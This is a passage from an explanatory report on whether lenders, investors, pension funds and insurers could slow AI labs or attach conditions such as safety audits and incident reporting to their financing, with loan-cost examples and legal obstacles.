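The first replacement rate seems closer to today's market, in which lenders are eager to finance data centres. A developer could probably raise the missing $360 million by asking its owners for more money or offering lenders a slightly higher interest rate. The second replacement rate is roughly what the coal miner CONSOL managed when most of its banks left. At that rate, the developer might have to delay part of its data centre.

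The lab could cover even $4.2 billion from savings if it were as rich as Anthropic, which had about $264 billion available after its share sale. It might also rent from another developer if the first one failed to build. The withdrawal would do more harm if computing power were scarce everywhere, because the lab would have no other developer to rent from.

### Whether funders could slow the labs

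The case for trying financial pressure on AI labs depends on the money they will need later. Anthropic's commitments are more than three times what it has available, so investors who don't matter to it this year might matter in 2029. Kemp and colleagues argue that investors have the most influence when a company is raising new capital, including when it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic has already done that, but it may need to raise more, and other labs may want to list.

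Lending is also concentrated, so campaigners have obvious targets. According to Crosman's report on the backlash, six large American banks, including JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America, are leading financiers of data centres. Campaigners know these banks well from their fossil fuel work, though in most cases the banks kept lending.

Kemp and colleagues suggest that founder control could help in one respect, because a dominant founder, once persuaded, can move a company quickly. They point out that Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone images, after its employees objected. But the pressure came from employees, whom Google could not easily replace, and the company's restraint didn't last. By 2025 Google had removed from its guidelines a ban on technologies likely to cause overall harm, according to the Business and Human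 Rights Centre. OpenAI had lifted its ban on military uses in 2024.

The case against is stronger at present. A lab can turn from banks to private credit, chip suppliers or wealthy investors, and its founders can ignore most shareholder votes. Campaigners in New York or London have little influence over a Chinese lab funded by a hedge fund or a parent company's profits. If campaigners slowed only American labs, some of the work would probably move to China, and many people worried about AI would not consider that an improvement.

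American politics would add to the difficulty. Under the debanking rules, a bank would be safer refusing a lab a loan because of doubts about repayment than because of public anger at AI. If several banks agreed not to lend to any lab until all the labs slowed down, the banks could face the same antitrust accusations as the climate alliances. The Texas coal case suggests that investors with shares in several labs could be sued for pressing them all to cut back.

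Labs face the same problem when they discuss a slowdown among themselves. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit gives banks another reason to act alone.

### Attaching conditions to the money

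Funders can stop an AI lab only if almost all of them refuse to finance it. Getting a lab to publish its safety incidents is easier, because it may agree rather than replace the funders who ask.

Suppose a data centre developer wants to borrow $12 billion, and its bank insists on an annual safety audit of the lab that will use the site. Another lender would skip the audit but charge half a percentage point more, or $60 million a year. If each audit costs $10 million, the developer should accept it. If the bank instead demanded that the lab stop training new models for six months, the lab would probably lose far more than $60 million and tell the developer to use the other lender. Campaigners could plausibly use loan conditions to get audits, disclosure and incident reports, but not a halt to training.

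Kevin Curtin of JPMorgan told Reuters that data centre builders must show they are complying with the loan's terms before the bank releases each payment. A bank could add a safety audit to those terms. But the borrower is the developer, not the AI lab, so the developer would have to put the same requirement in the lab's lease. The bank would also lose much of its influence once it had paid out the full loan, as the Dakota Access lenders did. And it would need a financial reason to require the audit, such as the risk that a serious accident would shut down the lab and stop the rent.

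The Business and Human Rights Centre recommends that pension funds make new commitments to venture capital firms conditional on keeping civilian data out of military systems and disclosing human rights risks. Many pension funds fear that a popular firm would turn them away. The centre replies that funds already negotiate fees and exclusion lists, and that firms would find it harder to refuse if several funds made the same request. That is true, but a firm with more willing investors than it needs can still choose the least demanding ones.

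Kemp and colleagues favour a similar approach for technologies with both good and dangerous uses. Investors would draw up watchlists of risky developers and likely misusers, then negotiate guidelines with the companies. A company might agree to disclose its contracts in areas of concern and hold board sessions on possible misuse. Investors would increase the pressure, and eventually sell their holdings, only if the company refused.

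Some conditions could bring a lab into conflict with its government. After a dispute over limits on military use, the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which can restrict a company's eligibility for government contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would challenge the decision in court. Other labs that adopted such limits at investors' request would take the same risk. Incident reporting should be less likely to provoke a government.

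Insurers have a more direct interest in safety because they pay when something goes wrong. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports early signs that some insurers examine a company's AI practices before deciding whether to cover it. An insurer could charge less to a lab that allowed outside testing, or refuse cover to one that hid its accidents. It can do neither if it excludes AI altogether, so campaigners who want safer labs may prefer insurers to stay in the market and ask difficult questions.
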